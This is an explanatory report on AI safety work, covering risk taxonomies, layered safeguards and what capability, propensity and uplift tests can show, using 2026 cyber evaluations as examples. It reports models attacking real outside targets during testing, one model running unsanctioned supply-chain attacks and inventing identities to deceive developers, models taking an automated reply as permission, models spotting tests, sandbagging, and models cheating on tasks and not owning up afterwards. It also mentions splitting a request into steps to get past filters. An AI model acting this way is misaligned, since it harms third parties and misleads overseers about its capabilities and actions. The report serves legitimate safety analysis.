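# AI safety work and who should ensure it: testing, monitoring and robustness under companies, private watchdogs, governments and treaties

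## What is AI safety work, and what is it meant to prevent?

AI safety is research and engineering that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defines the research side as work that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and rare but severe events. The field also includes a good deal of routine work inside companies, such as testing a model before release, training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring how customers use it and fixing what goes wrong.

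Much of the present concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code and operate other software, whereas older systems mostly did one job. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by over 100 independent experts. Few companies therefore attempt it. The best-known Western developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The frontier has no fixed size threshold, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, defines it by capability alone. Its definition also includes agents, which are systems that developers build on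 these models to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention.

An accident is harm that neither the developer nor the user of an AI system intended. In early 2018, for example, a self-driving car that the ride-hailing company Uber was testing hit and killed a pedestrian. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause, as when a teenager uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate from her photograph. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with contributors from 13 countries, reports steep growth in this sort of abuse and in AI-assisted cyberattacks.

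Structural risk is the risk of harm from incentives, competition or the interaction of many actors, rather than a single act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the example of nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI helps one state track another's submarines and missiles, the second state may feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even though every system works as designed and nobody misuses one.

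Doing safety work is a separate job from ensuring that it gets done. Engineers do safety work when, for example, they train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Ensuring it means making sure that they do this well and don't drop it to meet a deadline. Casper and colleagues argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for the companies that should use them.

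Assurance might come from companies, private watchdogs, governments or treaties between states. Companies can regulate themselves by setting and enforcing their own rules, alone or together. A company usually does this through a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Private watchdogs are non-state bodies outside the company that test, audit or publicly grade its safety work. Some of their staff may serve as embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Governments can pass laws and punish those who break them, and states can bind one another by treaty. All of these arrangements depend on verification, which means that someone other than the party concerned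 has to check that it is keeping its promise or obeying the rule or treaty.

### Four kinds of work and a risk equation

Hendrycks and colleagues divided safety research into four problems in 2021, and the division is still a handy map of the work.

Robustness is a system's ability to withstand hazards. Some hazards are unusual situations. A self-driving car, for example, has to cope with a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Other hazards are deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and the ability to keep behaving as intended despite them is called adversarial robustness.

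Monitoring means watching a system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions while it runs, to detect harm or signs of it. Hendrycks and colleagues also count inspecting a model for hidden functions as monitoring. Their example is a face-recognition lock that works properly for years but opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery, because an attacker trained that exception into it.

The other two problems are alignment, which concerns the aims a system pursues, and systemic safety, which concerns the conditions in which people build and run it, such as the security of the computers that hold it.

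A year later Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, tied these areas to a formula from general risk analysis:

Risk = Vulnerability × Exposure × Hazard

A hazard is a source of danger, and the term covers both how severe and how common the danger is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard. Vulnerability is how susceptible they are to damage when they do. The formula multiplies these three terms only to show that they interact, not to calculate a number. At a chemical plant, less dangerous chemicals lower the hazard, a site far from town lowers exposure, and protective clothing lowers the workers' vulnerability.

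According to Hendrycks and Mazeika, robustness lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, and alignment lowers the hazard from the model itself. Systemic safety can lower all three because it changes the model's surroundings.

Suppose an AI agent answers a company's email and can open its files. An attacker sends a message with hidden text that instructs the agent to forward the payroll. Robustness training makes the agent less likely to follow such instructions. Monitoring can limit the damage if the agent follows them anyway, by detecting the unusual attachment and holding it back. Alignment work aims to prevent the agent from doing something its owner never wanted even when there is no attacker, such as deleting complaints to empty the inbox. Systemic safety covers the conditions around the agent, including whether the company's network keeps intruders out and whether management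 gives anyone time to read the alarms.

The four areas match the formula's terms only loosely. For example, when monitoring leads a company to close a criminal's account, the company removes a source of danger, which lowers hazard as well as exposure under the definitions above. Hendrycks and Mazeika also divide much of the same research another way, into AI security, transparency and machine ethics. The four areas are best used to check for gaps, because a developer that spends its whole budget on one of them has probably not addressed some term of the formula.

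They also extend the equation by dividing the product by the ability to cope, meaning the ability to absorb and recover from harm. The field has given this ability more attention since 2022. Casper and colleagues group research by stage into assessing risks, developing safe systems and controlling systems after deployment. In 2026 they made societal resilience a fourth category because, they argue, the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough. Work on resilience includes repairing software faster in hospitals and power grids. But Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that if people lose control of a very capable system, their ability to cope may be zero, and no preparation for recovery would then help.

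Alignment is work to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers cannot write down everything they intend, so they train a model on a stand-in, such as the approval of human raters. A capable model may do well on the stand-in without doing what the developers intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, describes a system that confidently gives answers it has learned are wrong, and human reviewers do not catch the errors. Alignment also does not settle whose intentions the system serves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that faithfully does what people ask is also more useful to people with terrible aims. They think that alignment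 methods could in principle avoid this problem, and they propose relying on robustness and good governance to contain the danger in the meantime.

All four areas need testing, so it is not listed as a separate one. An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or helps people do. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. Robustness researchers attack a model to see whether it holds up, and monitoring teams plant known bad cases and count how many their monitor misses. Alignment researchers check whether a model behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved, and a security department may hire people to try to steal the model. A test measures how large a term in the equation is, but the risk falls only if people act on the result.

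They put safeguards in place, which are measures that stop a capable system from causing harm, such as refusal training, filters or access limits. Shah and colleagues use evaluations of dangerous capabilities to find out whether a model needs safeguards at all, then red-teaming to find out whether the safeguards are enough.

A developer can then assemble the results into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The easier argument is that the model is not capable of serious harm. If the model is capable of it, the developer must argue from how hard it was for the red team to get past the safeguards. Shah and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet know how to translate that difficulty into an overall level of risk.

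### Other ways of sorting the same harms

Researchers have produced a great many classifications of AI risk, and they disagree because they built them for different purposes.

Shah and colleagues sort harms by who, if anyone, is the adversary, so that each group calls for similar countermeasures. In misuse, the adversary is the user. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent ("knowingly" is used broadly enough to include a bias learned in training). Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems. A harm counts as structural only if no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have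 prevented it. Shah and colleagues warn that these categories don't cover every risk and that they overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself outside the company.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both everyday unreliability and loss of control, most of which Shah and colleagues would class as either mistakes or misalignment. Systemic risks, such as job losses or a decline in people's critical thinking, result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The European Union's AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, and Hendrycks and colleagues use "systemic safety" in a third sense.

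*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects risks from earlier classifications rather than seeking a single list. By March 2025, it included 1,612 risks from 65 classifications. It tags each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, by intent, and by whether it occurred before or after deployment. A second scheme sorts the same risks into seven subject areas. The published version, *The AI risk repository* (2026), has 1,725 risks from 74 classifications. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms, offers the MIT tags as one way to classify events.

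In the March 2025 data, 34% of the risks were tagged as intentional and 35% as unintentional. For the other 31%, the original documents did not make the intent clear. These are shares of the risks that people chose to write about, so they don't measure how often each kind of harm occurs. They do suggest that a scheme with only two categories, misuse and accident, would leave a large part of the literature unclassified.

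The World Internet Conference sorts AI risks into five categories. Four are based on the kind of harm or the thing harmed: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, and social cognition and structure. The fifth, catastrophic and existential risk, depends largely on how widespread and irreversible the consequences are. A cyberattack could therefore start in the first category and move into the fifth if its consequences became widespread and irreversible enough.

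Uber's self-driving car crash is a good test of these ideas because the accepted explanation changed. Investigators found, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had turned the brake off. Commentators had at first blamed a brittle vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

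| Scheme | What decides the category | Where the Uber crash goes |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, misuse, structural risk | Whether anyone intended the harm, and whether a single act caused it | Accident; with structural causes, for Zwetsloot and Dafoe |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Which kind of safety work bears on it | Robustness on the first account, systemic safety on the later one |
| Shah and colleagues | Who, if anyone, was the adversary | Mistake |
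| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malice, failure of a system, or wide deployment | Malfunction (though the report deals only with general-purpose AI) |
| Slattery and colleagues | Entity, intent and timing | AI on the first account, human on the later one; unintentional; post-deployment, if a road test counts as deployment |

Shah and colleagues' row is the surprising one because it classes the Uber crash as a mistake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to show why people need a structural view of AI risk, but it doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' definition of a structural risk, since one change to one system's safety controls (turning the brake back on) would have prevented it. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their paper on the grounds that standard safety engineering already makes severe harm from them very unlikely. They are writing about harm on the scale of humanity,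 and they say that technical work needs governance beside it to prevent a race to the bottom. Still, Uber had the safety engineering in the form of a working brake, which its engineers switched off.

In the MIT entry, Slattery and colleagues code each risk as its source presents it, without adding their own interpretation. A coder who applied that rule to the crash would have named the AI system as the cause if working from the first press reports, but people if working from the investigation. Counts of AI harms by cause therefore depend partly on how well the harms were investigated.

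### Whether the word "accident" hides negligence

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that dividing risks into accidents and misuse focuses attention on only the last link of a causal chain, the person who abused the technology or the system that went wrong. The usual remedies then target the same link: ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment of culprits. Looking further back along the chain reveals more places to intervene. They suggest asking whether the risk would have fallen if one individual had been more careful or less malicious. In many situations it would hardly have changed, because someone else under the same pressures would have done much the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than to look for what set it off.

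Their historical example is the First World War. Europe's interlocking railway timetables left governments to choose between mobilising completely at once and not mobilising at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped bring about a war that few of them wanted. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but any part they played did not result from a malfunction, since the trains ran as their builders intended.

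Krueger (2023), a machine-learning researcher, went further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. Existential risk ("x-risk") is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparable and permanent loss. He argued that calling such a catastrophe an "accident" absolves the people who research, build and deploy the technology. The word suggests an unforeseeable event, when developers more likely saw a painfully obvious risk and failed to take it seriously enough. He also objected to "misuse" because it suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world, and he thinks almost nobody wants that. In his view, most people are only somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everybody in return for a large benefit to themselves. He expects most existential risk from AI to be structural, like climate change, and he asked others to stop using the dichotomy without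 caveats.

Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied in the comments on Krueger's post that the word "accident" tends to invite blame when someone has deployed a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. "Structural", by contrast, sounds like an excuse, because it suggests that the structure was at fault and no particular person or organisation did wrong.

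Krueger granted that this was a good point about rhetoric. But he worried that people who hear "accident" conclude that developers should be more careful, and overlook the incentives that will keep pushing developers to be less careful.

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, defended the distinction for a more practical reason. He found that newcomers take talk of AI catastrophe to mean bad people using a powerful tool, even after many explanations, so he needed a word for a catastrophe that the people who switched the system on did not want. He noted that calling something an accident doesn't rule out blame, since President Carter's commission on "the Accident at Three Mile Island", the American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of it. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, thought that replacing "accident" with "recklessness" would backfire, because researchers who don't feel reckless at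 work would assume that the warning is for somebody else. But he also objected to "accident" because it sounds minor. Krueger still maintained that "a known side-effect is not an accident."

Krueger and Byrnes ended up closer than the post's title suggests. Krueger explained that he mainly objected to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy, and Byrnes agreed that the two categories don't cover every case. For example, two countries at war might each instruct an AI system to win, and the two systems together might kill everyone. "Accident" doesn't fit, because each system pursued the goal its makers gave it, and "misuse" is a strange name for national defence.

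Shah and Byrnes seem to be right about how people use the word "accident". People do blame companies for accidents, and a definition based only on intent leaves the question of negligence open, as it should. Krueger's point about remedies still holds, and Shah's own example, the 737 MAX, supports it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep pace with its competitors and pressured inspectors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. One can blame Boeing for all those deaths and still expect the next manufacturer in a hurry to do something similar unless the pressure changes. An accident can have both negligence and a structural cause behind it, so an inquiry that finds one should still look for the other.

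### Defence in depth

No single safeguard works every time, so safety engineers layer several in the hope that one will catch what another lets through. This practice is called defence in depth. For a frontier model, the layers against misuse might be refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of accounts over time.

Layering defences is appealing because several mediocre ones can combine into a rather good one. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of harmful events and the layers fail independently, so that an event that slips past one is no more likely to slip past the next. The share that gets through all three is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.9% is three. If the layers fail independently, each one that stops 90% of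 harmful events adds a full nine.

If half of each layer's misses come from one weakness that all the layers share, every layer fails together in 5% of harmful events. In the other 95%, each layer independently misses about 5.3% of events, so the events that get past every layer this way make up only about 0.01% of the total (0.95 × 0.053³). Altogether, about 5% of harmful events get through, some fifty times as many as if all the misses were independent.

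| Number of layers | Gets through if failures are independent | Gets through if half of each layer's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

After the second layer, more layers of the same kind add almost no protection. Even if only a tenth of each layer's misses are shared, about 1.1% of harmful events pass three layers, roughly ten times the rate if the layers failed independently. These percentages are invented for illustration and are not estimates for a real model, but the point about correlation does not depend on them. Testing each layer on its own cannot show that a stack of safeguards has a very low failure rate, because that rate depends on how the layers fail together.

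AI systems and their safeguards may share weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful output by breaking a request into smaller steps. If the refusal training, the input filter and the output filter all judge one message at a time, this may get past all three. Casper and colleagues report that frontier developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems. An overseer trained on similar data to the model it monitors could well share that model's blind spots.

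Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. A downloaded copy runs beyond the developer's monitoring and access limits, and its new owner can often retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. Publishing the parameters therefore weakens or removes most safeguards at once. Casper and colleagues regard careful filtering of the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove afterwards. Unlike the others, it is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

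This kind of diversity is more useful than another layer of the same type, and it applies to people as well as software. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the red team separate from the staff who design the safeguards, or bringing in outside partners, so that the testers don't inherit the designers' assumptions. Hendrycks and Mazeika list a stricter principle, common in safety-critical industries, called separation of duties, under which no single party can control or misuse a system alone. A company that builds, tests and monitors a model and also decides when to release it does not meet that standard, however many layers it installs, because all of this work is subject to the same budget and deadline.

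## What can testing show about an AI system?

A capability test checks whether a system can do something dangerous when told to try. A propensity test checks whether it does so without being told to. An uplift test measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with the system's help than without it. The same model can get very different results on these tests. For example, it may be able to break into a company's network but never attempt this unprompted, or it may answer virology questions better than an expert but be little use to a beginner working in a laboratory.

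A bad propensity is mainly a source of accidents, and high uplift is a source of misuse. The system's capability limits how severe the accidents or misuse can be.

### A capability test from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models for skill at hacking. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model its developer, Anthropic, had just announced. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the tests.

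Evaluators start from a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how. In AISI's threat model, an attacker who already has access to a company's internal network directs an AI model to take over the rest of it. The test has to resemble that attack. Many hacking tests are puzzles that each require one skill, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. But a real attack involves dozens of linked steps across many machines, so AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

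The next step is elicitation, the effort to get the best performance out of the model. In its cyber tests, AISI routinely has the developer's filters against hacking turned off to measure the most a model can do. It also told Mythos Preview explicitly to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the short chunks of text that a language model reads and writes). The model was still improving when it reached that limit. In separate work, AISI found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears and even how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. A capability score therefore depends partly on how many tokens the tester allows, and is best read as a minimum.

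AISI scored both full takeovers and steps completed. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never took over the whole network. If AISI had counted only takeovers, Opus 4.6 would have scored the same as a model that completed no steps.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A month later a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap that large in more than a third of such comparisons. Better evidence of progress came from a second range, "Cooling Tower", which The Decoder describes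 as a simulation of an industrial control system. The newer version was the first model to solve it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model's earlier failure there was hard to interpret, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so the test showed little about what it could do to industrial equipment.

The last step is a decision threshold, a level of performance tied in advance to an action. Companies set these in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework has a level called "Critical" for hacking. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software-security company Socket, a model can reach this level by planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets, or by finding unknown flaws in a range of hardened systems and turning them into working attacks without human help. "The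 Last Ones" could not settle whether a model had reached that level, because the network was weakly defended, nobody was watching it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company systems once it had access to them.

### Will the system do it unprompted?

Several times in 2026, AI agents asked only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation attacked real outside targets. In one case, during AISI's own testing, models took 19 actions against third parties, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI then designed a test of models' tendency to behave this way.

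AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before its public release, and two older OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software the victim relies on, rather than attacking the victim directly. The prompt asked each model to complete a cyber evaluation. Other language models simulated everything around the tested model, including the internet, so no action touched a real system. AISI again ran the test with the filters off, to see what the model attempted when nothing blocked it.

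*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports how often each model carried such an attack through to the end. Astra did so in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then changed the prompt to clarify that the model was allowed to attack only named systems inside the test environment. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions don't fully explain its behavior.

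The newer model also often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The 29.2% figure doesn't reflect this behaviour, which matters to anyone who plans to put a human in charge of approvals.

Completing an attack also takes skill, and the older models are worse at hacking. Part of the gap between 6.3% and 29.2% may therefore come from attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol started but could not finish. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since AISI found that Astra engaged more often in a range of unsanctioned activities, including some that need little technical skill.

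OpenAI got the opposite ranking from a test it built after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. The test checks whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

Both results can be correct, because a propensity test measures behaviour only in the situations the tester thought of. Astra may have learned to stay in scope in situations like the one in July but not in general. That would fit both results, but two tests are too few to establish it. OpenAI has other evidence in Astra's favour, including simulated workplaces where it was much less likely than Sol to lose data or make unauthorised transactions. Still, the two percentages favour different models as the safer one, and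 anyone who had seen only one percentage would have drawn a confident conclusion from it.

### Does the system help a person do it?

The best way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, as in medicine. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and no instruction in the techniques. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each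 sample came from.

Hong and colleagues' main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

These results leave open whether the models helped, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models that cut people's chances of success to about a quarter and with models that more than doubled them.

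Other measures point to a modest benefit. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing in a dish), 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, just short of statistical significance. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with a language model, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, opinions of language models' usefulness fell among participants who had them and rose among those who didn't.

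The trial ran from June to August 2025, with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 (GPT-5 arrived near the end). Developers have since replaced these models several times. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst a frontier model could do, and the limit of 2.62 doesn't apply to the models of late 2026. An uplift trial takes months to run and more months to write up, so the models it tested are usually out of date by the time the results are published.

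### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a developer tests a model 1,000 times for some dangerous behaviour and never sees it. The true failure rate might be zero, or it might be low enough for 1,000 tests to miss.

If a model fails with probability p on any one occasion and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, since at any higher failure rate passing them all would be even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

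| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

A popular model might handle ten million requests in a short time. To bring the upper bound on failures down to one in those ten million requests, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure. A single failure would matter a lot if it led to an attack on a hospital's computers, but hardly at all if it were a rude answer.

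The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble a random sample of real use. Both assumptions are often false. If the 1,000 tests consist of 50 scenarios in 20 different wordings, and all the wordings of a scenario tend to pass or fail together, the developer effectively has about 50 tests and a bound of 6%. A person trying to make the model fail does not choose requests at random, so the bound does not apply to deliberate attacks.

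Evaluators can improve on these figures by choosing test cases that are more likely than ordinary use to cause a failure. If the model passes 1,000 of those, its failure rate in ordinary use is probably well below 0.3%, though how far below is a matter of judgement. AISI has also released a tool that runs a test only until the estimate is precise enough, which frees computing time for the cases that need it.

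A failed test is much easier to interpret than a clean one, because a single failure proves that the behaviour is possible, but no number of clean tests can rule it out.

### Tests that differ from the real world

Studies in biology have measured a gap between how well AI models do on tests and how much they help people in practice. Leading models outperform experts on written benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, but in Hong and colleagues' study, similar models made little difference to whether beginners finished the core tasks. The researchers suggest that benchmark questions, which experts write in technical language, overstate how much the same model will help a beginner. A beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and participants who used them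 more did no better in cell culture.

Cyber tests raise the same problem. AISI followed "The Last Ones" with a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took over the research part of the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

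The network was still fairly artificial. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that it had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off one set of Windows security features because they did not work well in the simulation. The network also had no real users and none of the cloud services most companies rely on. AISI did not run an uplift test, which would measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

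An artificial test can understate the danger as well as exaggerate it. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security, said that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test could well understate the risk for a company with old software and no security staff.

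Evaluators have responded by making their tests more realistic. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, describes tasks that use current off-the-shelf software and hardware. The test designers planted no flaws, so a model has to find weaknesses that were already there. On the easy tasks, the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra.

The absence of a catastrophe after a release is weaker evidence about an AI system's danger than some sceptics think. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes their argument about Mythos Preview, which is that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch brought no catastrophe. In the risk equation, a test with the safeguards off measures something close to hazard, while the harm that follows a launch also depends on exposure and vulnerability. A quiet launch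 may mean that the test overstated the hazard, that the safeguards worked, or that attackers had not yet used the system.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it notices signs that it is being tested, and a model can be very good at spotting them. AISI once put an AI agent in a closed test environment and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

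AISI named this as the main limitation of its propensity results for Astra. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, so the test would understate the danger. It might also attack more freely because it thinks the targets are fictional, in which case 29.2% would be too high. AISI had the same doubt about the incident in its own testing, even though those targets were real. Its researchers did not know when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it took the situation to be fictional.

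A related worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, which would make a dangerous capability look absent. AISI has compared ten detection methods in an exercise where some researchers tried to find sandbagging that others had hidden.

Evaluators can make the test environment more realistic, and they can check the reasoning a model writes as it works for signs that it has noticed the test. OpenAI also relies on this reasoning, but says its results for Astra show a need for methods that go beyond it. Evaluators can also compare simulated behaviour with real incidents. AISI did this for Astra and concluded that the model could possibly attempt the same attacks outside a simulation. This comparison only works for kinds of failure that have already happened, and AISI calls detecting new kinds an urgent and open technical problem.

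### Faulty, easy and gamed tests

A test can also be faulty. In Zero Energy, a mistake in a router's setup let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that the models had in effect started as if someone had already broken in. The result is still important, but it shows only what the models can do once inside, not whether they could have got in. AISI plans to correct the fault and test both starting positions. In September 2026 OpenAI also had to revise Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly.

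Faults like these are normal in any experiment, and the remedy is to correct them without being swayed by the result one hopes for. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one laboratory task after their trial had ended but before they learned which participants were in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour one group.

Other tests work until models become too good for them. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 each. By the same arithmetic as before, 12 successes in a row imply a true success rate above about 78%. But a test that one model always solves can't show whether the next model is better.

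OpenAI met this problem with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, which also raised the suspicion of contamination, meaning that the answers had been in its training data. OpenAI replaced the benchmark with 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public, and Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Using new questions is a good way to avoid contamination, but they don't stay new, so somebody has to collect more for each generation of models.

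Models also cheat on tests, which AISI defines as taking an action that is out of scope or explicitly forbidden in order to complete a task. Every model it examined tried this at least sometimes in its cyber tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often did not disclose it when questioned afterwards, so testers have to read the record of what each model did. AISI has published software to help with this.

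Even a tester who catches all the cheating must decide how to count it. Suppose that in 100 runs a model succeeds honestly 60 times, succeeds by cheating 12 times and fails 28 times. Its score is 72% if cheating counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure, and 68% if the tester discards those runs. Each rule is defensible, because a model that cheats might or might not have been able to solve the task honestly, and a real attacker wouldn't care whether it cheated. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says which rule they used. The same runs are also evidence about the model's propensity to cheat, which a tester would measure by counting the 12 cheating runs.

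### Safety cases

Tests can mislead in many ways, so a list of scores can't show by itself that a model is safe to release. Someone has to explain why the scores support that conclusion, and a safety case is one way to write that explanation. It has a claim, an argument that breaks the claim into parts, and evidence for each part.

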